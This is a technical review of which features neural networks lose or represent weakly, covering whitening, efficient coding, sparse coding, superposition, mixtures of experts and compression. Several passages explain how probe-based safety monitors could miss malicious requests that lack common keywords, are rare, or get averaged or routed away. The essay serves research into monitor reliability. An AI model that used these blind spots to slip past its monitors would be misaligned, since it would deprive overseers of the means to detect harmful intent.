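Low-variance features are a problem for monitors because linear probes tend to rely on high-variance ones. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues trace this to the usual penalty on squared weights (*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, 2026). If one feature has a hundredth of another's variance, it needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the output, which makes the penalty a hundred times as large. A probe may therefore choose the higher-variance feature even if the other is more reliable.

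*Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Holstege and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a reliable feature and a misleading one. The misleading feature was five times as large and matched the label 90% of the time in training. When it stopped predicting the label, an ordinary probe did poorly, but one trained on whitened data was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples.

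A probe also needs examples that separate the features. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even without perfectly balanced data. In their tests on ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, retraining helped little when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the original data, and helped a lot when the data was better balanced. If malicious requests in a monitor's training data nearly always contain certain keywords, the monitor may learn the keywords and miss malicious requests that lack them, even if the model represents the intent.

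### Evidence from larger models

*Representation biases* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. It describes a study by Fel and colleagues in which ResNets trained on ImageNet tended to learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more, though complex features still contributed to their decisions.

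ResNet-50 and BERT-Base are far smaller than current language models, and the controlled experiments mostly used simpler data. A language model also has to predict text on almost every subject, so it can use far more features than a bird classifier. The experiments give reason to suspect that rare features, complex features and features that accompany an easier cue will be weakly represented in language models, but they don't provide a formula for how weakly.

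## What does a penalty on activity remove?

The networks in the previous section neglected features even though nothing in their training limited how much they could store. A brain has such a limit because neurons use energy every time they fire. Engineers impose a similar limit on artificial networks by adding a sparsity penalty on activity. Theories of *efficient coding*, which neuroscientists have developed since the 1950s, predict what a limited system should keep.

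### Removing redundancy

*Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that "efficient" originally referred to information, not energy. The psychologist Fred Attneave observed that natural images are highly redundant, because nearby points tend to have similar brightness. Suppose that black and white are equally common in an image and that neighbouring pixels match nine times out of ten. Storing two neighbours separately takes 2 bits, but once the first pixel is known, the second adds only 0.47 bits of information. A code that exploits this can store each pair in about 1.47 bits on average, without losing anything.

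Horace Barlow proposed that the retina and later stages of the nervous system recode their input in this way, so that a limited number of nerve fibres can carry as much new information as possible. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) describes how Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich extended the idea to noisy channels. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, as in bright light, the best filter removes the correlations between neighbouring points. When the signal is weak, the best filter averages neighbouring points, which suppresses noise but blurs fine detail. Real retinas change with light level in much the same way.

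### Codes that save energy

If neurons only maximised information, most would fire far more often than they do. *Metabolically Efficient Codes in the Retina* (Balasubramanian and Berry, 2001) estimates that a neuron able to time its spikes to within 5 milliseconds would transmit the most information at about 100 spikes per second, firing in half of the 5-millisecond intervals. The output cells of the salamander retina fire 1 to 5 times per second. Spikes use a lot of energy, so these cells may be firing less to save it.

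Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, worked out how often an energy-saving code should use each of its symbols. Suppose there is no noise and sending symbol k costs energy Eₖ. If pₖ is the probability of using symbol k, the best code maximises the entropy while keeping the average energy, Σ pₖEₖ, within a budget. The solution is

pₖ ∝ exp(−βEₖ)

Here β is unrelated to the β of the information bottleneck. A smaller budget means a larger β. Each extra unit of energy a symbol uses makes it less common by the same factor.

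If the aim is instead to send the most information per unit of energy, β is set so that the terms exp(−βEₖ) add up to exactly 1. Suppose silence uses 1 unit of energy and a spike uses 10. The best code then spikes 16.5% of the time and sends 0.26 bits per unit of energy, compared with 0.18 for a code that spikes half the time. Each spike carries 2.6 bits and each silence 0.26, in proportion to the energy they use.

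Symbols that use more energy should therefore be rare, but the code need not drop rare events. The derivation assumes that the encoder translates every input into symbols without loss, and it can do so by reserving the high-energy symbols for unusual inputs. If the energy budget is too small to encode everything in the input, the encoder must discard something, and Balasubramanian and colleagues do not specify what it should discard.

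When there is noise, the best code also avoids symbols that the receiver often mistakes for others. Balasubramanian and Berry tested this on 12 cells from salamander retinas, using a randomly flickering screen. They treated each burst of spikes as a symbol, measured its noise by repeating the same flicker 30 or 60 times, and estimated the energy it used by simulating a cell. They report that the distribution of burst sizes closely matched the prediction. Because the whole screen flickered together, the test shows how the cells used their symbols but not which details of a scene they would drop.

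### Dropping the weakest components

Rate distortion theory does predict what to drop, provided that someone specifies how bad each error is. Take independent Gaussian components and use squared error. Describing a component of variance σ² with an average error of D takes

R = ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits

if σ² is larger than D. Otherwise it takes no bits, because always guessing the average already gives an error of σ². Each further bit cuts a component's error to a quarter, so it helps most where the error is largest. The best code therefore leaves the same error D in every component it stores. This rule is called *reverse water-filling*: D is the water level, and components with less variance than D disappear. The table shows three components at D = 0.5.

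| Variance | Error left | Bits used | Variance recoverable from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The components in the earlier Gaussian bottleneck example got the same numbers of bits, but the bottleneck ranked them by how well they predicted a target and ignored their variance. Reverse water-filling uses only variance, so multiplying the third component by 10 would raise its variance to 25 and its allocation to 2.8 bits without adding any information.

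A penalty on activity limits the size of activations rather than the number of bits, but its effect is similar to that of reverse water-filling if the activations are noisy. Suppose a unit stores one component, multiplied by a weight, plus noise of variance 1, and training minimises the squared error plus γ times the unit's average squared activity. The best weight is then zero for any component with variance below γ. At γ = 0.5, the three components get 0.75, 0.25 and 0 bits, so the penalty removes the same component as reverse water-filling. Without noise or rounding, the penalty might remove nothing, because the network could shrink its activations a thousandfold and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate.

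### Sparse coding

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced a method that describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary, with a penalty that makes most of the coefficients zero. If x is the image, A the dictionary and z the list of coefficients, a common version of the cost is

½‖x − Az‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The patterns have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the patterns. When trained on patches of natural images, sparse coding learned small oriented patterns, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

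The effect of the penalty is easiest to calculate when the patterns are *orthonormal*, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Let cᵢ be the coefficients that reproduce the image exactly. The cost then splits into a separate term for each coefficient:

½(cᵢ − zᵢ)² + λ|zᵢ|

For positive zᵢ, the derivative of the objective is zᵢ − cᵢ + λ, so the minimum is at zᵢ = cᵢ − λ when cᵢ is greater than λ. If cᵢ is positive but smaller than λ, the objective increases as zᵢ rises from zero, so the minimum is at zero. Negative coefficients shrink toward zero in the same way. This rule is called *soft thresholding*. With λ = 0.5, coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.4 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

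Shrinking the larger coefficients loses no information, since anyone who knows λ can undo the shift of 0.5. But every coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero, which erases the differences among them. Most dictionaries are not orthonormal, and their overlapping patterns can substitute for one another in representing the same part of an image, so this rule is only a rough guide to what they drop. It is also only a rough guide for sparse autoencoders, which apply similar penalties to a network's activations.

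Soft thresholding acts on each image separately, whereas reverse water-filling depends on a component's variance over all images. Suppose a rare feature is absent from 99% of images and has a coefficient of 5 or −5 in the rest. Its variance is 0.25, the same as the component that reverse water-filling dropped. Soft thresholding keeps the feature whenever it appears, with a coefficient of 4.5 or −4.5. Field argued that natural images suit a sparse code because much of their structure, such as edges, is usually absent but strong when present. However, the dictionary must first learn a pattern for the feature, and a very rare feature contributes little to the training error.

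Weak features are more likely to be removed, and thresholding can hide them more thoroughly than noise does. Suppose some property of a text gives a coefficient of 0.4 at each of 100 tokens. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide the property at any one token, but averaging over all 100 would reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 and make the property easy to detect. Averaging can't recover the property if thresholding sets the coefficient to zero at every token.

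### Efficient codes without a penalty

A network can develop what looks like an efficient code even if nothing penalizes its activity. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: VGG16, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. They measured how much each layer's activations changed when they slightly rotated a striped pattern. Like people, all three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in natural images.

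Untrained networks did not show this pattern, and shuffling the trained weights removed it. Training on photographs rotated by 45° made networks more sensitive to diagonals, but they kept some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical lines, which the researchers traced to the architecture. The results for colour were clearer. ResNet18 was most sensitive to the hues that were most common in ImageNet, and when the researchers shifted every hue by 90° before training, its sensitivity shifted to match.

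Training included a small penalty on the weights but none on activity. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the effect to the order in which gradient descent learns. For example, a one-layer linear network can learn to reproduce its input from weights that start at zero. After training for time t, in suitable units, it passes on a fraction 1 − exp(−σ²t) of a component with variance σ². For variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, the fractions at t = 1 are 98%, 63% and 22%. By t = 10, the first two are almost 100% and the third is 92%. Longer training can therefore restore a weak component that the network hasn't finished learning, but not one that a permanent limit excludes.

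Common features may also be more useful, so the researchers separated frequency from usefulness. They trained a small network to identify the orientation of stripes, with the most common orientation appearing three times as often as the least common. They deleted more labels for common orientations, so that each orientation provided the same total information about the labels. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. Frequency alone was not enough, though, because the network did not learn features that contained no information about the labels.

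These networks run without noise, so low sensitivity to a feature does not mean they have erased it. But any noise would hide changes in the rarer orientations and hues first.

### Networks trained to save energy

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained networks only to save energy in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*. Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, and received sequences of ten digits in numerical order, with 0 following 9. At each step, a unit added its pixel's brightness, x, to a signal p from the other units, and passed the sum through ReLU. Training minimised the average of |x + p|. It could change only the connections between units, so the network could not turn down its input from the image. To save energy, it had to predict the next image and cancel it.

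The networks learned to cancel the general shape of the expected digit, and their predictions became more precise as each sequence went on. The remaining activity seemed to come mostly from differences in handwriting. About 17 of the 784 units supplied the longer-term predictions. When the researchers disabled these units, the network kept making the same rough prediction, which resembled the median of all the digits. Its energy use also stopped falling after the second image. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. Sequences of small colour photographs gave similar results.

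A monitor that read only the units with the strongest image input could therefore miss a feature because the network predicted it. The network as a whole may still represent the feature, since it needs some information about the upcoming digit to cancel that digit's input. Ali and colleagues did not measure how much information the networks retained.

When the researchers penalized the units' outputs after ReLU instead of |x + p|, the networks used strong but imprecise inhibition. With ReLU, enough inhibition would silence every unit and erase the image. Penalizing |x + p| discourages this because it penalizes a large negative sum as much as a large positive one.

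Later experiments used richer tasks. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) gave a network patches of natural scenes and signals about its next eye movement. Trained with the same kind of energy penalty, it learned to inhibit the patch it was about to receive. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* describes a network trained to classify images while saving energy. Its feedback connections learned to predict the input, which the researchers could reconstruct from feedback alone.

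### Hebbian learning and binary codes

Two studies from 2026 tested other ways of producing compact codes. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compared a Hebbian rule with backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, in networks that kept about 10% of their connections. A Hebbian rule strengthens connections between units that are active together. This version also makes units compete and allows only positive weights.

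After training, they froze each network and added a variational bottleneck like that of Alemi and colleagues. They then divided the bottleneck's estimated information about the frozen layer by its estimated information about the label. A low ratio means the bottleneck kept little beyond what the task required. The table shows results for video clips, which pretrained models had already summarised, and for handwritten digits.

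| Task | Learning rule | Accuracy | Bits kept per bit about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips, one hidden layer | Backpropagation | 62.8% | 25 |
| Video clips, one hidden layer | Hebbian | 60.7% | 21 |
| Video clips, five hidden layers | Backpropagation | 59.1% | 189 |
| Video clips, five hidden layers | Hebbian | 56.9% | 21 |
| Handwritten digits | Backpropagation | 96.5% | 9.3 |
| Handwritten digits | Hebbian | 91.7% | 12.1 |

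Across three video datasets and both depths, the ratio was on average 5.4 times as high with backpropagation as with the Hebbian rule, but backpropagation did better on the digits. In networks with one hidden layer, backpropagation restricted to positive weights reached ratios about as low as the Hebbian rule's, so that restriction may explain much of the Hebbian rule's saving.

These results are only indirect evidence about what a penalty on activity removes. The Hebbian networks had no such penalty, and the ratio does not show which features were lost. The ratio also measures what the added bottleneck kept from the frozen layer, which may be much less than the frozen layer contains.

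Ramos and colleagues compared four methods for turning handwritten digits into codes of 1,024 bits, with exactly 16 active. Three of the methods divide the bits into 16 groups of 64 and activate one bit in each group. Such a code can carry up to 96 bits of information, and telling apart the 1,000 test images takes only about 10, so even a code this sparse can represent every image differently. The researchers instead tested whether similar images received similar codes.

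Codes that used all their bits equally often were expected to preserve less similarity between images. This held for one method, an autoencoder, which separated the ten digits best when it used its bits unevenly. But a Hebbian method used its bits almost as evenly as a random code and still preserved some similarity. In one version of the Hebbian method, an image's nearest neighbours by code showed the same digit more often than its nearest neighbours by pixel. On that measure, most methods improved as they used their bits more evenly.

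Sparse coding did worst of the trained methods, probably because of how the researchers made its output binary. They kept the 16 largest coefficients and replaced each with 1, so coefficients of 2.5 and 0.5 became identical.

### When the important signal is rare and weak

Maximising information treats all bits as equally valuable, and squared error treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007), in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, object that some bits matter far more to an animal than others. By the time an animal acts, the moment it perceived has passed, so they propose keeping the information about the past that best predicts the future. This is an information bottleneck with the future as its target. *Bayesian efficient coding* generalises efficient coding theory differently, by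 allowing any measure of how bad an error is. Maximising information is then a special case, and other measures can lead to very different codes.

Reverse water-filling can also account for importance. If errors in the third component, whose variance is 0.25, matter four times as much as errors in the others, the code should treat its variance as 1 and give it half a bit. Predicting what the code drops then requires knowing each component's importance as well as its variance.

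The training loss determines how important a feature is to a trained network. A sign of malicious intent that appears in one request in 10,000 may survive if missing it raises the loss enough on those requests. If only an outside monitor uses the sign, nothing in training offsets its rarity or weakness. The stripe experiment by Benjamin and colleagues found that greater frequency and more informative labels each made the network more sensitive to an orientation, which supports this distinction.

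The frequency of a signal can also change after training. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* notes that a code efficient for one distribution of inputs is inefficient for others. A model trained on few requests for help with cyberattacks might therefore represent them weakly, even if they became common in use.

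## Which features vanish when a layer is too narrow?

A layer's width limits how many numbers it can pass on, while a penalty on activity limits how large they are. If the input has more features than the layer has numbers, the layer has to drop some features or make them share numbers.

If a network that uses only weighted sums compresses its input to m numbers and rebuilds it with the smallest possible squared error, it keeps the top m principal components and discards the rest. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) recounts this classical theorem. When the features vary independently, the principal components are the features themselves, in order of variance. With variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, a layer of width 2 reproduces the first two features exactly and erases the third. Reverse water-filling also dropped the third feature, and under both methods differences in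 importance can change the ranking.

If features are correlated, the principal components are mixtures of them. For two features of equal variance that usually appear together, the top component is their sum and the next is their difference. A layer of width 1 then keeps only the sum, which shows that a feature is present but not which one.

### The toy model of superposition

Adding a single nonlinear step allows a layer to keep more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is usually zero, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

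h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the weighted squared error

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction in which the layer stores feature i, so the activation h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero.

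If the features' directions are perpendicular, each feature can be read exactly, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. With more than m features, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Storing more features than dimensions despite this *interference* is called *superposition*.

Superposition helps when the inputs are sparse, meaning that most features are absent from any given input. (Nothing in this model penalizes activity.) Overlapping features then rarely appear together, and ReLU can remove much of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features stored in a plane, in directions 120° apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which makes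 all three exactly right. If two are present at strength 1, each reads as only ½. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no reader of the activation can tell the two apart. But if each feature appears independently in one input in 20, all three appear together in only one input in 8,000.

Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The arrangement depended on how often the features were zero.

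| Share of feature values that are zero | Arrangement | Features kept | Capacity of each kept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two perpendicular directions | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | Two pairs pointing in opposite directions | 4 | ½ |
| 90% | A pentagon | 5 | 2/5 |

When the layer dropped features, it dropped the least important ones. A feature can have its own dimension, share one with other features, or disappear, depending on its importance and how sparse the inputs are.

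The last column shows *feature capacity*, the share of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Two equally long vectors in opposite directions have ½ each. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so a layer can give one feature more only by giving others less. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises work by Scherlis and colleagues on the best way to divide this total, in which less important features tend to share dimensions.

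### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition can be solved by hand. Shi and colleagues take two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The layer stores a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU reader estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is correct unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and it misses both. It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear reader explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are.

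| Probability that a feature is present | Variance explained by ReLU reader | Variance explained by best linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 89% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% |

Sharing the dimension is also better than dropping a feature. If the layer stored only f₁ and always read f₂ as absent, the expected squared error would be p. Storing both features gives an expected squared error of 2p², because both are misread with probability p². At p = 1%, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

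Most of the information that the linear reader misses is still in h. At p = 1%, the two features together contain 0.16 bits of information, and h retains 99% of it. The only loss is that h is the same for an input with both features as for one with neither.

The 50% limit applies to a linear regression, which must estimate the feature's value from a weighted sum. A probe that flags f₁ whenever h exceeds ½ does much better, because it fails only when both features are present. A monitor that applies a threshold to each token could therefore work well here. But if it averages h over a prompt first, f₂ at one token can cancel f₁ at another.

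### The price of keeping a feature

Language models presumably have far more than five features. Guo and colleagues studied the same toy model with up to 65,536 features, and most of their reported runs used n = 10,000. In the main experiment, every feature was equally important and equally common, and each input contained an average of E = 50 features. When a feature was present, its strength was uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

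The error from omitting a feature depends only on the feature, not on the layer's width. If a feature is present with probability p = E/n, the best constant guess has an expected squared error of (4/3)p − p², or about 0.0066 for these features.

If the layer keeps the feature, the error comes from interference:

1. Reading one feature picks up a little of every other feature present. When features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between directions of length 1 is at least about 1/m. The interference therefore has a variance of about (4/3)E/m.
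2. Most features are absent from any given input, and interference could produce a false reading for each of them. A negative bias suppresses these. In the theory, the best bias removes readings below √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the interference, where ln is the natural logarithm. For these features, that is about 3.3 standard deviations.
3. The bias also lowers the readings of features that are present. Longer vectors can compensate for the average reduction, but not for the differences between weak and strong features.

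The remaining error per feature, when the layer keeps all of them, is approximately

(2/3) × (E²/nm) × ln(n/E)

Doubling the width halves this error, while doubling the number of features present roughly quadruples it. In a narrow layer, interference makes keeping every feature worse than omitting some. The layer should therefore keep all of them only above a critical width m\*, which grows in proportion to

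E ln(n/E)

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, this expression equals about 265. At half that width, the error from keeping a feature equals the error from omitting it, but each feature the layer keeps also interferes with all the others, which doubles the critical width.

The constant that multiplies E ln(n/E) is uncertain. The derivation gives 1 for this distribution of strengths, but it assumes a more extreme limit than the experiments reach. The derivation also predicts that more variable strengths require a wider layer, whereas the trained networks needed a narrower one. Guo and colleagues treat the trained networks as representing all 10,000 features at widths of 350 and above. A more exact numerical version of the theory, which still makes the simplification of dividing features into two groups, closely matched both the number of features kept and the error.

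Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, gives an expression of the same form. According to Shi and colleagues, methods that search for a sparse explanation can recover any combination of k features out of n from a number of measurements that grows as k log(n/k). A single linear map doing the same needs a width that grows almost as k². Both figures are for recovering every possible combination. Training minimises only the average error, so the toy model can fail on rare combinations with little effect on that average.

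The critical width also isn't a limit on how much the layer could store in principle. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, estimate how many dimensions an ideal code would need. If H is the number of bits needed for a feature's strength, each feature requires

p + (1/H) × (entropy of whether the feature is present)

dimensions. With 16-bit strengths, the 10,000 features would fit into about 78 numbers of 16 bits each. The toy model needs several times as many because it can store features only as directions and read them only with a weighted sum, a bias and ReLU.

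### How many features are lost, and which ones

Below the critical width, the features in the trained networks split into two groups, one with vector lengths of about 1 and the other with lengths near zero. Differences between the features in the data don't explain this split, since all the features were equally common, equally important and independent. Omitting some features works better than storing all of them weakly because each omission reduces interference for the features that remain.

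When Guo and colleagues trained networks from ten random seeds, the fraction of features kept varied too little to see in their plots. But their theory cannot predict which features will survive because it treats them all alike, so the random starting weights and training examples must determine that. Information bottleneck theory likewise could not predict which handwritten digits would merge.

A feature vanishes completely if its vector has zero length, but a very short vector still leaves a trace that a little noise or rounding would hide.

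Even the narrowest layers kept more features than they had dimensions. Placing an extra feature in the opposite direction to an existing one, as in the two-feature example, removes an error proportional to p and adds one proportional to p². In theory, when features are extremely sparse, the number kept rises in proportion to the width, at about 38 features per dimension in this example, until none are missing. The features in the trained networks were not sparse enough for this, and the number kept per dimension rose with width and peaked around the transition.

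It is easier to predict which features a narrow layer will lose when some are more common than others. Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the feature ranked i proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε means more unequal frequencies. More common features were more likely to survive, and the rarest were the last to gain a vector as the layer widened. Common features also took up more of the available dimensions, which reduced the interference they received. As frequencies became more unequal, the average error fell, but the width needed to keep every feature rose.

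Importance also affects which features a narrow layer drops. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a layer of width 8 on 32 features, each 10% less important than the one before and absent from 95% of inputs. The layer dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well.

The clean split between kept and lost features disappears when frequencies are very unequal. It held up to an ε of about 1, but at ε = 2 the lengths of the vectors varied continuously with frequency. Word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so a language model could be near the point where the split breaks down. If so, it might represent rare features weakly instead of dropping them.

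Guo and colleagues also varied how much the number of features present changes from input to input. When inputs had 20 features on average, greater variation raised the critical width. This matters for text, because a dense technical passage presumably contains more features than a greeting. But in the extreme case where all features always appear together at fixed strengths, one dimension would be enough to represent them.

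### Telling a lost feature from a thinly spread one

A layer can keep a feature even when the feature's measured capacity is low. When Bal repeated the toy experiments with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent from 99% of inputs, every feature had a measured capacity of about 0.08, below the audit's cut-off of 0.1 for features that might be missing. But the average squared length of their vectors was 1.40, compared with 1 for a feature that has its own dimension. The layer had kept all 160 features, and each overlapped slightly with many others. Bal calls this *diffuse sharing* and recommends checking the length of a vector before concluding that its feature is lost.

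Part of the confusion came from Bal's formula, which uses ‖wᵢ‖² instead of the standard ‖wᵢ‖⁴. Under the standard formula, 160 features sharing 20 dimensions equally each have a capacity of 0.125, which is above the cut-off. Bal's formula can also give a capacity of 1 to a vector of almost no length. This probably explains why the audit reports that all 160 features had their own dimension in a layer of 20 when no inputs were zero, which is impossible. The audit's counts of features with their own dimension are therefore unreliable, at least for inputs with few zeros.

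Checking the length still makes sense with the standard formula. Even when a layer of width 350 represents all of 10,000 features, their average capacity is at most 0.035.

Bal also found that too little training can look like superposition. In a control experiment, 20 features had 20 dimensions, so none needed to share. After 1,500 training steps, the audit still classified about 8% of features as sharing when 95% of the values were zero, and about 82% when 99% were. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the error was almost zero. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network learns it slowly. Rare features are also the first to disappear when a layer is too narrow, so only longer training or a wider layer can show whether the cause is too little training or too little width.

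### Mixtures of experts

Some large language models divide a layer into separate subnetworks, called experts, and use a small router to send each token to only a few of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a toy version of this design, known as a mixture of experts, in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Each expert was a copy of the toy model with its own weights, and the router chose experts based on the input.

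The mixtures used less superposition than an ordinary layer with the same total number of dimensions. In one comparison with 20 features, an ordinary layer of width 6 kept ten, while three experts of width 2 kept eight. Another comparison used 100 features and a total of 20 dimensions, divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts there were, the fewer features the model represented per dimension. The mixtures tended to represent no more than about one feature per dimension, while the ordinary layer represented well over one.

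Chaudhari and colleagues' comparison supports their suggestion that mixtures of experts may be easier to interpret than an ordinary layer, but not their suggestion that mixtures may perform no worse. The ordinary layer had lower error at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Mixtures did better in some tests where each expert was as wide as the whole ordinary layer, which gave the mixture more dimensions in total. With two features and a width of 1, the ordinary layer dropped one feature when features were often present, while the mixture was much more likely to keep it. The mixture did not have this advantage with three features at the same width. The boundaries between keeping, sharing and dropping a feature were sharp in the ordinary layer but gradual in the mixtures.

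With routing, the same feature could be readable in one context and missing in another, because the rest of the input affects which expert is used. If the router sends an input to an expert that does not represent the feature, that expert's activation will lack it, even if another expert would have kept it. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries information around the experts, so a monitor that reads the residual stream may still find the feature.

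### How far the toy model reaches real language models

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for evidence in how a model's loss changes with its width. They call superposition *weak* if a layer represents only the most frequent features, and *strong* if it represents all features with some overlap.

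They first compared weak and strong superposition in the toy model. They produced weak superposition with ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. For strong superposition, they reversed the decay so that each feature's vector moved towards a length of 1. When superposition was weak, the error was close to 4/3 times the combined frequency of the missing features. For example, if the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), doubling the width should cut this error by only about 29%. When superposition was strong, the error came from interference, and doubling the width roughly halved it for a wide range of frequency distributions.

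At equal widths, the networks with strong superposition had lower errors, which fits the theory of Guo and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' experiments used 1,000 features, with an average of one present at a time. If the features were equally common, the critical width would be only about 7, but the narrowest layer tested had a width of 10. So weight decay seems to have removed features that the layers had room for, and a forecast based only on width and the data could underestimate what a network loses.

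Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They report strong superposition and a loss that falls with width as the toy model predicts. Some superposition is expected, because a model with more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a few thousand dimensions must overlap its token vectors if it represents every token. The stronger claim, that real models keep all their features, is harder to establish from the loss. In the toy model, omitting a feature that appears once in a million inputs adds only about 0.0000013 to the total error, so a language model could omit many such features without visibly changing how its loss depends on width.

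The formula for the critical width suggests that the number of features present at once matters far more than the total number. With a constant of 1, a layer of width 4,096 could keep a million equally common features if about 545 were present at a time, or a billion if about 270 were. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how many are present at once, and real features are neither independent nor equally common.

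Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, provides a more direct test. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka distilled a language model into narrower ones. In models below a critical width of the same form, E log(n/E), the loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a feature in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and preferred properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By that definition, researchers would need to train a much larger network to find out what a smaller one had missed. Methods that extract features from a model's activations can find only the features it kept. To detect a missing one, a researcher has to start with a known property of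 the text and test whether any probe can recover it.

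## What do pruning, quantization and sparse weights remove, and can the loss be forecast?

Companies often shrink a language model after training so it needs less memory and runs faster. The two main methods are *pruning*, which sets some weights to zero, and *quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Moderate compression usually changes average scores very little, but the losses tend to be concentrated in particular inputs and facts. For questions with short answers, researchers can now forecast a good part of the loss.

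### How the two methods work

The simplest kind of pruning removes the smallest weights in several rounds, and training continues between rounds so that the remaining weights can compensate.

Quantization can apply to weights, activations or both. A common version works as follows:

1. Take a list of numbers and find the largest, ignoring signs. Divide it by the largest whole number the format can store, which is 7 for a typical 4-bit format. The result is the step size.
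2. Divide every number in the list by the step size and round to the nearest whole number.
3. Store the whole numbers and the step size. Multiplying them gives back approximate values.

For the list 8, 0.4, 0, 0, the step size is 8/7, or about 1.14. Quantization preserves the 8 but rounds 0.4 to zero, because 0.4 is less than half a step. One large value can therefore cause many small ones to be rounded to zero, much as soft thresholding sets small values to zero.

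### What an average hides

A one-percentage-point drop in a network's accuracy over 1,000 equally common classes could mean that every class lost one point, or that 20 classes lost 50 points each and the rest lost nothing.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for concentrated losses of this kind. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the test images on which the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from the unpruned networks' most common prediction.

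| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a changed prediction, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The first row of losses means little, because about 50 classes would seem affected by chance alone at the 5% significance level. Storing the weights in 16 bits barely changed accuracy but also changed the predictions for 2,019 images, so many of the changes under light pruning probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Heavy pruning clearly had a larger effect. Quantizing to 8-bit integers affected at most 144 classes.

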